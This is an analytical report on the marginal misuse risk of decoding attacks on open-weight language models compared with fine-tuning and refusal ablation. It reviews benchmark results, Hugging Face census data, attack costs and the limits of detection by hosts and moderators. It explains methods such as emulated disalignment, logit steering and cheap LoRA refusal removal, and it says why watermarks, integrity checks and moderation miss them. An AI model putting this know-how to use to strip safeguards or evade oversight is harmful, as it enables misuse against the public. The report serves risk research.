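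Lin and colleagues tested a dozen fine-tuned models and a dozen ablated ones, along with the models they came from, on 55 harmful requests. The fine-tuned models answered 78% of the requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 21% for their originals. The ablated models answered 68%, compared with 13% for theirs. Keyword matching is a crude measure, but GPT-4o's ratings showed the same pattern. On a 5-point scale of harmfulness, both kinds of modified model averaged above 4, and the originals averaged below 2. The ten-percentage-point gap between the methods means little, because the samples were small and the two groups started from different models.

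### Unlocking knowledge and adding skill

Ablation only unlocks knowledge the model already has. Fine-tuning mostly does the same, but it can also add skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists optimising a model for harmful applications separately from undoing its safety training.

The difference matters most for models that never learned the dangerous material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's original training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to acquiring that knowledge through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added later. An attacker with enough data and patience could still teach such a model part of what it lacked. Ablating its refusals, prefilling its answers or changing its sampling settings would not supply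 the missing knowledge. Logit steering is a partial exception because a small helper model with specialist knowledge could supply some of it, but someone would first have to train the helper.

If fine-tuning removes refusals about as thoroughly as a decoding attack, it can therefore do everything the attack can for a misuser, and sometimes more.

### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested that condition most systematically, in *TAMPERBENCH*. They attacked 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks.

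They used nine attacks. Six train the model on harmful examples:

- full fine-tuning
- LoRA
- full fine-tuning on examples translated into French
- three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which adds jailbreak wording to the examples so that the model learns to give in to it

Two more attacks train the model on harmless text, to imitate a developer who weakens refusals by accident. The ninth, the embedding attack, does not change the weights. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector before processing it. The embedding attack inserts vectors that correspond to no word and adjusts them until the model complies.

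Fine-tuning has many settings, and a poor choice can make a vulnerable model look robust. For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues let an automatic search try 40 combinations of settings. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 measure that combines refusal, specificity and convincingness, and tested general ability with MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects. Out of the 40 they kept the most harmful result that had cost the model no more than a tenth of its original accuracy. If $S(\lambda)$ is the harmfulness score under settings $\lambda$, $U(\lambda)$ the accuracy and $U_0$ the accuracy before the attack, they looked for

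$$\max_{\lambda} S(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\lambda) \ge 0.9\,U_0$$

Without the limit, the search can favor attacks that badly damage the model's capabilities. When full fine-tuning pushed one 8B Qwen model to its highest harmfulness score, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied with requests but would have been of little use. The limit is a good general safeguard against this, because large drops on MMLU-Pro usually came with large drops in mathematics, coding and instruction-following. But it is a poor guide to biology ability, because changes on a test of laboratory research skills showed no correlation with changes on MMLU-Pro.

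Every one of the 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. The six harmful training attacks had similar average scores.

| Attack | Mean harmfulness across the 21 models |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, setting helpfulness against safety | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, change of style | 0.76 |

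LoRA worked almost as well as full fine-tuning. The top method in the table also scored higher than any other attack on 14 of the 21 models. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90 under the most effective attack on each.

The components of the score give a better idea of what such numbers mean. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Llama 3 8B Instruct still refused 10% of requests. Its answers scored 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness, so the StrongREJECT formula gives

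$$0.90 \times \frac{4.82 + 4.75 - 2}{8} \approx 0.85$$

Fine-tuning removed about nine in ten of this model's refusals, and the answers that replaced them scored near the maximum for detail and confidence. Some other models were already partly harmful before any attack, such as Mistral 7B Instruct, which scored 0.64.

The components of the harmfulness score also support the view that these attacks unlock existing ability rather than create it. After the attacks, the smallest Qwen base model refused about as rarely as the 8B one, 12% of the time against 10%. Its harmfulness score was lower, 0.76 against 0.84, because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. Hossain and colleagues warn against mistaking the lower score for resistance to the attacks.

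### How firm the result is

The exact scores depend on the judge. Hossain and colleagues first used a general-purpose language model to apply the StrongREJECT criteria. When they switched to a smaller model trained for the task, the average score for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76, but most comparisons between models stayed the same.

Size doesn't seem to protect a model from fine-tuning. In a smaller set of trials with LoRA, Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8B version, and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. FAR.AI's work on the much larger DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with this. It isn't entirely independent evidence, because several of Hossain's co-authors also work at FAR.AI.

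Published defences largely failed. The most effective of the five defended versions of Llama 3 8B lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full-strength attacks while leaving the model's abilities intact. This agrees with an assessment cited by Tse and colleagues that tamper-resistant safeguards are promising but hard to make robust. All the tested defences tried to protect refusals, so the result doesn't extend to models that lack the hazardous knowledge in the first place.

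A search over 40 combinations of settings also represents a patient and competent attacker. Someone who copies a recipe from the internet and runs it once may get a worse model, because more refusals survive or because the training damages it, so for that person the scores are an upper limit. The scores are closer to what people can expect from a modified model whose maker did the search and published only the best version.

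### What TamperBench leaves open about decoding

None of the nine attacks is a decoding attack. The embedding attack is the closest, because it works while the model runs and doesn't change the weights. But it alters the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes it a form of tampering.

The embedding attack, which inserts vectors into the prompt, raised harmfulness comparatively little in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The comparison with fine-tuning was uneven, so this result does not establish that attacks at run time are weaker than training. Each run of the embedding attack took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so Hossain and colleagues used one published configuration and did not search for a better one. The result is also little evidence about prefilling or logit steering, which exploit the model's tendency to continue whatever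 it has begun.

TamperBench's results still limit how much a decoding attack could add. If skilled fine-tuning brings an undefended 7B or 8B model to between 0.86 and 0.90 on a scale that ends at 1, even a perfect decoding attack could score only 0.10 to 0.14 higher. The scale measures willingness to answer and the apparent quality of the answers, but not their accuracy, where a decoding attack could in principle have a larger advantage. The limit also doesn't apply to a misuser who can't fine-tune and has no modified model to download, because they start from a much lower score.

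### Models that other people have modified

Modified models are easy to find. The most recent census, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 modified models and 8,164 compressed copies of them, which store the weights at lower precision so that the models fit on ordinary computers.

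At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. By contrast, three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Removing an account now may slow the supply, but it does not delete copies that other people have already downloaded or reposted.

Making an original also takes less skill than it used to. Before November 2025, according to 10a Labs, it required a working knowledge of a language model's internals. A free program then automated refusal ablation, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (NPR/WYSU, 2026) reports that the process can take as little as a few minutes. By May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 ablated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

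Evidence of what people do with these modified models is weaker. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended one, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. But a language model did the classifying in a single pass, and nobody checked a sample by hand. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review a smaller set of 229 GitHub applications, and judged only 14 malicious, about 6%. All 14 offered "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, and one imitated Hitler. The two studies used different definitions and samples, so the true share could be far from both figures.

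Legitimate users also want models that don't refuse. WYSU mentions cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks. It also describes an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the automated ablation program. One exchange proves little about people who misuse models in general, but it shows how easily someone looking for help can find a method that doesn't involve decoding.

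### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face by July 2025, and 10a Labs reported 3,471 eight months later. The second figure is lower because it measures something different, not because the number of such models had fallen.

Most of the gap comes from compressed copies, which make up about three-quarters of Lin and colleagues' total. They identified only 1,620 trained or fine-tuned models, 548 ablated models, and 744 models made by merging the weights of several others. Including compressed copies and merged models brings the 10a Labs total to 12,182.

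The definitions also differ. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had refusals to remove. Their most popular entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B v0.1, a base model that its developer released without refusal training. The 10a Labs census counts only models whose safety behaviour somebody deliberately changed, which is closer to what "modified model" means here.

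*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives a third figure of 8,608 repositories by September 2025. The count comes from a keyword search that used "roleplay" as one of its terms, so it probably includes models whose refusals nobody had modified.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Method | Keyword search, then sorting by a language model | Tracing of links between models and training data, then a neural network | Keyword search with filtering rules |
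| Base models that never refused | Excluded by definition | Included | Not the target of the search |
| Compressed copies | 8,164, counted separately | 8,647, in the total | In the total |
| Headline figure | 3,471 originals | 11,598 models | 8,608 repositories |

Keyword searches can miss modified models with uninformative names and descriptions. On a set of models with known labels, Lin and colleagues found that keyword matching classified 74% correctly and their own method 99%. The 10a Labs census may have missed models in the same way, and it has no measured error rate. All three counts leave out models that people share privately or on other sites.

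Whatever the exact total, there are only a few thousand distinct modified models, and most of the rest are copies of them. A misuser would care less about the number than about whether any of these models is good enough.

### When a download replaces a decoding attack

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of requests, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. The sample favoured the larger and newer models in each family, so the results aren't an average across all available models, but a person choosing a model would also tend to favour larger and newer ones.

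For many would-be misusers, the realistic alternative to a decoding attack is therefore to download a copy of the same model that someone else has already modified. In the earlier notation for marginal risk, such a copy raises the value of a person's best existing route without requiring any skill at removing refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves. Both obstacles shrink once somebody else has done the work, while a decoding attack still requires each user to find and run suitable software.

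The argument is strongest for small models from well-known families. 10a Labs found that 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a good home computer. Llama and Qwen models account for much of the total. Someone who wants to misuse one of these models will usually find several modified versions, and can try another if the first still refuses.

An unpopular model may have no downloadable copy with its refusals removed. This matters only if the model can do something harmful that popular models can't, because otherwise a misuser can choose one of those instead. If the model is small, the misuser could also run the automated ablation program on it, so a decoding attack would add little risk even when no such copy exists.

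Even a modified model may refuse the one request that someone cares about. On average, the modified models that Sokhansanj tested still refused or failed to answer a fifth of the requests, and those that Lin and colleagues tested refused about three in ten. A decoding attack could help overcome the remaining refusals, and it is as easy to use on a modified model as on the original.

The gap is more serious for new models, because nobody can modify weights before they are public. The Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and needed further hardening. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. On 31 August, a start-up launched a version with its refusals ablated, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型*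 (2026). The start-up says this version kept the model's reasoning and coding abilities and still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

In this case a decoding attack had at most a three-day head start. The delay may be longer for less prominent models, which fewer people want to modify, and for models that someone has to fine-tune because ablation doesn't remove their refusals cleanly.

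GLM-5.3 is also too large for most ordinary users to run. It needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so they can neither use a free modified copy nor interfere with the model's decoding. Size gives decoding attacks an advantage only among people who have enough hardware to run a very large model but not enough to fine-tune it, and only while no suitable modified copy exists.

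Even those people may not need a decoding attack. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but if their figures are right, the original model refused so unreliably that a decoding attack or fine-tuning had little left to remove.

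## Is a decoding attack cheaper than fine-tuning?

Zhao and colleagues presented logit steering as a cheap substitute for fine-tuning a large model, but fine-tuning has since become much cheaper. An attacker pays for fine-tuning once, whereas steering adds a cost to every answer, so which is cheaper depends on how many answers the attacker wants.

### One-off costs and costs per answer

An attacker who fine-tunes a model spends almost all the money and effort before getting the first answer. The attacker needs example data, computing time and enough skill to run the training, usually with some trial and error. After that, the modified model costs no more to run than the original.

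A decoding attack may need almost no preparation, but any work it adds to generation recurs with every answer. Steering runs two extra models alongside the target. Repeated sampling multiplies the computing needed for an answer by the number of tries. Prefilling adds almost no computing, but somebody has to write each opening.

The skill required is harder to measure. Fine-tuning takes some judgement about settings, while steering takes software that keeps three models synchronized. The LessWrong post *White box attacks on the best open weight model* was written by a newcomer who, within about a month of starting to learn about AI safety, got Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, to give detailed answers to a standard set of harmful requests. One account can't show how typical this is, but it suggests that a model's size alone doesn't prevent a motivated beginner from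 attacking it successfully.

### The falling price of fine-tuning

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) report in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they spent under $200 on the 70B model, including generating the training data and renting a single graphics processor. One rented processor was therefore enough for the model that Zhao and colleagues later described as resource-intensive to fine-tune.

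A year later, in *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50 of computing, and those of the 8B version in five minutes for less than $0.50. Newer methods cut the times to 30 minutes for the 70B model and one minute for the 8B. Removing the 8B model's refusals on a free online service took half an hour. The fall from $200 to $2.50 exaggerates the change because Volkov reused existing collections of about 5,000 and 18,000 questions and answers and counted only the computing.

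Prices for harmless fine-tuning are a useful check on the cost of removing refusals. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained more than 40,000 small LoRA adapters to study how fine-tuning changes a model. Training one adapter for an 8B Qwen model took 42 seconds and cost about two cents, at a rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor. It used 270 questions and answers, more than the hundred or so that can be enough to remove refusals. The two cents excludes the cost of the data and is an average over several adapters trained at once, so training one alone would cost more.

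For some of these runs, generating the data cost more than training on it. Goel and colleagues spent about $120 generating 8,860 sets of news stories, or 1.4 cents a set. Training a 4B model on one set cost about 0.2 cents.

People who don't want to manage hardware can pay a hosted service by the token to fine-tune a model. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists the price of training an 8B Qwen model on one such service, Tinker, as $0.44 per million tokens from July 2026. At that rate, one pass through 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost $1.10.

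The most relevant recent figures come from *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which used versions of two current models with weakened refusals. The version of Google's Gemma 4 31B cost about $16 for data and $9 for training, and the version of gpt-oss-120b cost about $5 and $4. The larger model was probably cheaper to train because it uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

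Someone who searches for the best fine-tuning settings pays for every training run but pays for the data only once. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each fine-tuning attack. At the gpt-oss-120b prices above, a search of that size would cost about $165. A thorough search on a large model can therefore cost hundreds of dollars, though few misusers would need to be so thorough.

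Tamper-resistant safeguards add less to the cost of fine-tuning than their test results suggest. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model resists thousands of training steps, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Outside testers have usually broken such defences within several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues leave open whether obtaining the training data is a serious obstacle. It could be if the model never learned the hazardous material, because the attacker would then need accurate specialist text and not just examples of compliance with harmful requests.

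### What steering adds to each answer

A model generates each token with one forward pass, which computes logits from the text so far. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses the common rule that training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token. The forward pass accounts for roughly $2N$ of these, so an attack that avoids backward passes needs about a third as much computation per token as training.

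Zhao and colleagues count one forward pass and no backward passes on the target model for steering, about a hundred backward passes for fine-tuning, and about a thousand forward and a hundred backward passes for attacks that search for an effective prompt. The comparison with fine-tuning is somewhat misleading because fine-tuning is done once, after which the model can answer any number of requests, while steering needs the helper models for every token of every answer. The count also leaves out any training of the helpers.

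Two 7B helpers beside a 70B target add about 20% to the computation, since together they have a fifth as many parameters as the target. Two pruned helpers of 1.3 billion parameters each add only 3.7%, but the attack's success rate on AdvBench falls from 99% to 74%.

These percentages hold only when every model uses all its weights for every token. Many of the largest open-weight models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only a few of their parts. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, according to LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). Two ordinary 7B helpers would add 1.4% to its weights but about 44% to its computation.

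### The cost of the helper

The near-perfect success rates for steering depend on a helper model that somebody has already fine-tuned. When Zhao and colleagues used an unaligned base model instead, the success rate on Llama 2, measured by keyword matching, fell to between 35% and 40%.

An attacker who fine-tunes a helper has already done most of the work of fine-tuning the target, because both need the same examples, software and skills. Steering saves only the difference in computing cost between fine-tuning the helper and fine-tuning the target, which is roughly $2 on Volkov's figures for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.

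An attacker can use one helper to steer several larger models that share its vocabulary, as Zhao and colleagues did with 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. The attacker could also avoid training a helper by downloading a modified small model, which is easy to find for popular model families. This could be useful when a small model has a modified copy but a larger model in the same family does not.

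But the cost of fine-tuning can be shared in the same way. The LoRA corrections in Volkov's tests took up less than 100 megabytes, and anyone with the original model could add one to their own copy.

### Emulated disalignment

One form of steering avoids the altered helper altogether. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, combine a model with its own base version, the one that existed before refusal training. Many developers publish both. If $P_B$ is the base version's probability for a token and $P_R$ the probability after refusal training, the attack samples from

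$$\tilde{P}(y) \propto P_B(y)\left(\frac{P_B(y)}{P_R(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The ratio measures how much refusal training lowered each token's probability. The attack starts from the base version's probabilities and shifts them further in the opposite direction.

As an invented example, suppose the base version begins to comply with probability 0.60 and the refusal-trained version with probability 0.05. At $\alpha = 0.5$, compliance gets a weight of $0.60 \times \sqrt{0.60/0.05} \approx 2.08$ and refusal a weight of $0.40 \times \sqrt{0.40/0.95} \approx 0.26$. These weights give compliance a probability of about 0.89, higher than in either version.

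Zhou and colleagues tested four model families on three sets of requests. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 21.3% of the time when instructed to be malicious, and emulated disalignment raised the figure to 37.0%. The refusal-trained version gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time under similar instructions. These rates can't be compared with the higher ones for ordinary steering, because half the requests in this test were harmless and automatic classifiers judged the answers.

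This partly answers the objection that steering depends on fine-tuning. It shows that an attacker doesn't need an altered helper, but the base version alone already produces much of the harm. In a separate experiment, emulated disalignment did better than actual training for harmfulness on moderately aligned models. It did much worse on the most strongly aligned ones, where its answers tended to be too short to be very harmful. Emulated disalignment also runs two full-sized models for every token, which roughly doubles the computation, and it works only if the developer has released the base version.

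### The break-even point

Let $F$ be the one-off cost of fine-tuning the target and $f$ the one-off cost of preparing a decoding attack, including any helper. Let $c$ be the price of generating one answer and $d$ the attack's overhead as a fraction of that price. The total costs of $n$ answers are

$$C_{\text{tune}} = F + nc$$

$$C_{\text{decode}} = f + nc(1+d)$$

Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

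$$n = \frac{F-f}{d \times c}$$

The decoding attack is cheaper than fine-tuning only if the attacker wants fewer answers than the break-even number. If fine-tuning costs $50, the helper is free, an answer costs one cent and the decoding attack adds 20% to that cost, the overhead is 0.2 cents an answer. The break-even number is then $50 divided by 0.2 cents, or 25,000 answers.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases. All the inputs are illustrative, although the cheap run matches the recent price for gpt-oss-120b.

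| Case | F | f | d | c | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with a free helper | $50 | $0 | 0.2 | $0.01 | 25,000 answers |
| The same, with cheaper answers | $50 | $0 | 0.2 | $0.002 | 125,000 |
| Steering against a cheap fine-tuning run | $9 | $0 | 0.2 | $0.01 | 4,500 |
| The same, if the attacker trains the helper | $9 | $7 | 0.2 | $0.01 | 1,000 |
| Emulated disalignment | $50 | $0 | 1 | $0.01 | 5,000 |
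| Sampling 100 times per request | $50 | $0 | 99 | $0.01 | About 50 |
| Prefilling | $50 | $0 | Almost 0 | $0.01 | No practical limit |
| Steering against a downloaded modified model | $0 | $0 | 0.2 | $0.01 | 0 |

One cent per answer is high for commercial use. *EduIllustrate* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5 at $2.22 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token answer costs about a fifth of a cent. Cheap answers favour steering, because a 20% surcharge on them adds very little. But a commercial host spreads the cost of its hardware over many customers, and someone who rents a large machine for a few private requests may pay far more than a cent for each.

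If computing is the only cost, prefilling is cheaper than fine-tuning for any realistic number of answers. Zhao and colleagues object that someone has to write the openings, which adds a labour cost. If each opening takes a minute of time worth $15 an hour, prefilling costs an extra 25 cents an answer and the break-even point drops to 200 answers.

The formula also counts every answer as a success. If an attack succeeds only 36% of the time, as steering with a base-model helper did, the attacker must generate nearly three answers on average to get one that succeeds. Repeating a failed request may not help, since some requests are much less likely to succeed than others.

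Steering with a free helper is cheaper than fine-tuning for most individuals, who want tens or hundreds of answers, but it can never save more than *F* − *f*. Someone who wants 20 answers saves just under $50 in the first case and just under $9 against the cheap run. These are small sums for a person who already has a machine that can run the model.

### Do trillion-parameter models restore the advantage?

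The best argument that larger models give steering an advantage over fine-tuning is that fine-tuning needs more memory. Full fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for every weight, and Volkov says it takes more than 780 gigabytes for a 65B model. LoRA on compressed weights has closed most of the gap in memory. Lermen and colleagues say it takes 35 gigabytes or more for a 70B model with four-bit weights, which is about the size of the weights themselves.

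For a model with a trillion parameters, even a modest percentage increase in memory requires a lot more hardware. Spheron, a company that rents out processors, estimates in its guide *Kimi K2.5* that the model needs 577 gigabytes of memory to run at four bits per weight. Compared with running the model, the guide estimates that LoRA needs roughly 50% more memory and full fine-tuning about four times as much. Applying those ratios gives the following rough comparison.

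| Use of Kimi K2.5 | Approximate memory |
|---|---|
| Running it | 577 GB |
| Steering it with two 7B helpers | 584 GB |
| Fine-tuning it with LoRA | 865 GB |
| Emulated disalignment, with two full-sized models | 1,150 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 2,300 GB |

A machine with eight 80-gigabyte processors has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run and steer the model but, on these estimates, not enough to fine-tune it. Steering therefore has an advantage for the owner of such a machine, provided that a small model with the same vocabulary exists. Zhao and colleagues suggest that software could translate between different vocabularies, but they did not test this. Emulated disalignment needs a base version of the model instead of a small model, and Kimi K2's developer published one, but the attack would take more memory than LoRA.

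Better software is reducing even this advantage. LMSYS (2026) reports a 12-hour LoRA run on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, using the released four-bit weights and the same processors for training and generation. The open-source project KTransformers moves most of a model from graphics memory to cheaper ordinary memory. According to its documentation, LoRA on a model with 671 billion parameters requires 70 gigabytes of graphics memory and 1.3 terabytes of ordinary memory. Its developers report adapting models to harmless tasks, such as medical questions, within hours.

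Attackers can also fine-tune on rented computing. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in December 2025, and Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* lists a per-token price for training the newer model. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 safety evaluation in which researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 with less than $500 of computing.

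A cost of $500 could deter some people, and it is ten times the figure in the first break-even example. But running the model privately is expensive too. At $2 an hour per processor, the eight-processor machine costs $16 an hour, so $500 pays for about 31 hours. Kimi K3 needs a larger machine. Its weights are a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast, and just holding them in memory would take 20 such processors, at $40 an hour. At this scale, the cost of running the model probably excludes more people than the extra cost of fine-tuning it.

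## Is a decoding attack harder to detect?

A decoding attack changes no weights, so it leaves no modified copy of the model to find. This helps a misuser only if someone would otherwise have looked. Few individuals own a machine that can hold a trillion-parameter model, so most people who want to use one depend on someone else's hardware, and its owner may monitor what they run. Modified copies of smaller models can be found too, because people share them on public websites.

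Let $q_r$ be the probability that somebody detects and stops a misuser who takes route $r$, and let $v$ be the harm that person would otherwise do. If fine-tuning and a decoding attack are equal in every other respect, the decoding attack adds

$$(1-q_{\text{decode}})\,v-(1-q_{\text{tune}})\,v=(q_{\text{tune}}-q_{\text{decode}})\,v$$

This cannot exceed $q_{\text{tune}}\,v$. If detection stops only 2% of the people who use modified models, even an undetectable alternative adds at most 2% of $v$ per person.

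### On a private machine

Someone who runs a model at home can change its decoding or its weights without anyone else seeing. The chance of detection is therefore close to zero for both attacks, so decoding attacks don't add risk by being harder to detect.

The download is the only step that someone else could record. People planning a decoding attack and people planning to fine-tune both start by downloading the official release, and neither group stands out among the other downloaders. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Downloading a modified model is slightly more conspicuous, but a record of it would not narrow the search much. Lin and colleagues found 25 models without proper safeguards that had each passed a million downloads, although some were ordinary base models.

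### On a model-sharing site

A modified model on a public site has a name, a description and an account behind it, and anyone who objects can report it. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository there opens a public discussion. Prefilling an opening or changing a sampling rule doesn't involve uploading anything, so there is nothing on the site to report. Logit steering is easier to detect because it usually needs a modified helper model, which somebody may have published there. Emulated disalignment doesn't need a modified helper because it uses only the developer's own releases.

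In practice, few modified models receive any visible sanction. Lin and colleagues found Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label on 1,916 of their 11,598 models, or 16.5%. They took the label to mean that the site had found a breach of its content policy. But according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders can add the label themselves, so the share that moderators caught could be much lower. Visitors can also click through the warning. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the label is meant to spare people violent and sexual content they did not ask for, so a model that helps with hacking but produces neither might never carry it.

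Automatic scanning for malicious code does not detect missing refusals. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the security company Protect AI runs such scans on models hosted on the site. The scans protect people who download a file from being hacked, but a model can lack refusals because of its weights, without containing any malicious code.

Hugging Face does remove some models, but its removals are hard to predict. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, the same account still offered another ablated GLM-5.3, and other accounts offered models marketed for cyberattacks. The site's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code,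 but someone can remove a model's refusals without designing it for either purpose. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one model and left the others.

A model may remain available elsewhere even after one site removes it. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, about a third, on at least one of five other sharing sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 image models made to imitate real people, and that users then uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face.

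Moderation is so patchy that someone choosing between a modified model and a decoding attack has little reason to avoid the modified model for fear of detection. That could change if sites searched for such models instead of waiting for reports, as Lin and colleagues recommend. Their classifier suggests that a search is feasible, but it relies heavily on what uploaders disclose about a model's origins, and uploaders who expected a search could omit or falsify that information.

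A published modified model leaves a file that moderators can remove, but its visibility also lets it spread, because other people can download that file. A decoding attack leaves no such file. Lin and colleagues describe Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. It ran on two published models without refusals, under new names that hid their origin. Its customers did not have to find a model or handle any weights. The operator of such a service could use a decoding attack instead, but would have to maintain special software around the model, whereas a modified model runs in any standard program. Alan Woodward, a security researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and unrestricted mass distribution.

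### On a hosted service

Many companies run open-weight models for paying customers. If a customer prefills an answer, the host's copy of the weights stays as the developer released it. An integrity check, which compares a short digital fingerprint of the files with the developer's, would find a match. Provenance tools, which trace a model's origin and history, would not find anything wrong either.

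| Tool | What it can establish | Modified model | Decoding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity check | Whether the files are the official release | Files differ | Files match |
| Watermark in the weights | Which model this is | May become undetectable | Weights still carry it |
| Watermark added during generation | Which model wrote a text | Whoever runs the model can switch it off | Whoever runs the model can switch it off |
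| Heritage inference | Whether one model descends from another | Reveals the parent model | Finds only the official model |
| Proof of training | Whether training followed a stated process | Does not cover later changes | Remains valid |

A developer can watermark a model's weights by training an unusual behaviour into the model or by adding a faint pattern of noise to its parameters. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can each make current watermarks undetectable. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that somebody removed a model's refusals, since ordinary users also compress and fine-tune models.

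Heritage inference compares the weights of different models and can reconstruct their family tree. It would help a developer find descendants of its model, but somebody would still have to test how each one behaves, because a version adapted to medical questions and a version without refusals may have the same parent. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Existing methods also have difficulty with merged models, which have several parents. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models and found no mention of provenance tools.

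These limits matter most to an outside auditor. A company could run the official weights with altered decoding, pass every check on the model itself and still sell harmful answers. To detect this, the auditor would have to inspect the surrounding software or test the service's answers. This scenario is inferred from how the tools work, not from an observed case of a deceived auditor.

A customer who attacks a hosted model can hide much less, because the request, any prefilled text, the settings and the answer all pass through the host's computers. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports decoding-style attacks through interfaces that return only text, including hosted versions of open-weight models. A single answer could take hundreds of requests or more, which a host that monitors traffic might well notice. The experiments show that such attacks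 can work on a hosted service, but not that they would go undetected.

### On a fine-tuning service

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can reject suspicious training data and test the finished model before anyone uses it. Lin and colleagues urge training services and cloud companies to vet training data more strictly. Stricter vetting might give a customer a reason to try decoding instead of fine-tuning.

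Screening training data can miss attacks. Casper and colleagues list reliable detection of disguised training data as an unsolved problem. The data may also contain nothing harmful. Some modified models were trained on ordinary conversations with the refusals deleted, and a filter for dangerous text could pass every one of those conversations.

Prefilling and access to token probabilities look like ordinary product features, because developers use prefilling to set the format of an answer and probabilities to estimate how confident a model is. A company that inspects every training file but ignores these options could stop harmful fine-tuning and miss a decoding attack on the same model. This is the most plausible argument that decoding attacks are harder to detect, but it isn't backed by measured detection rates for either kind of attack.

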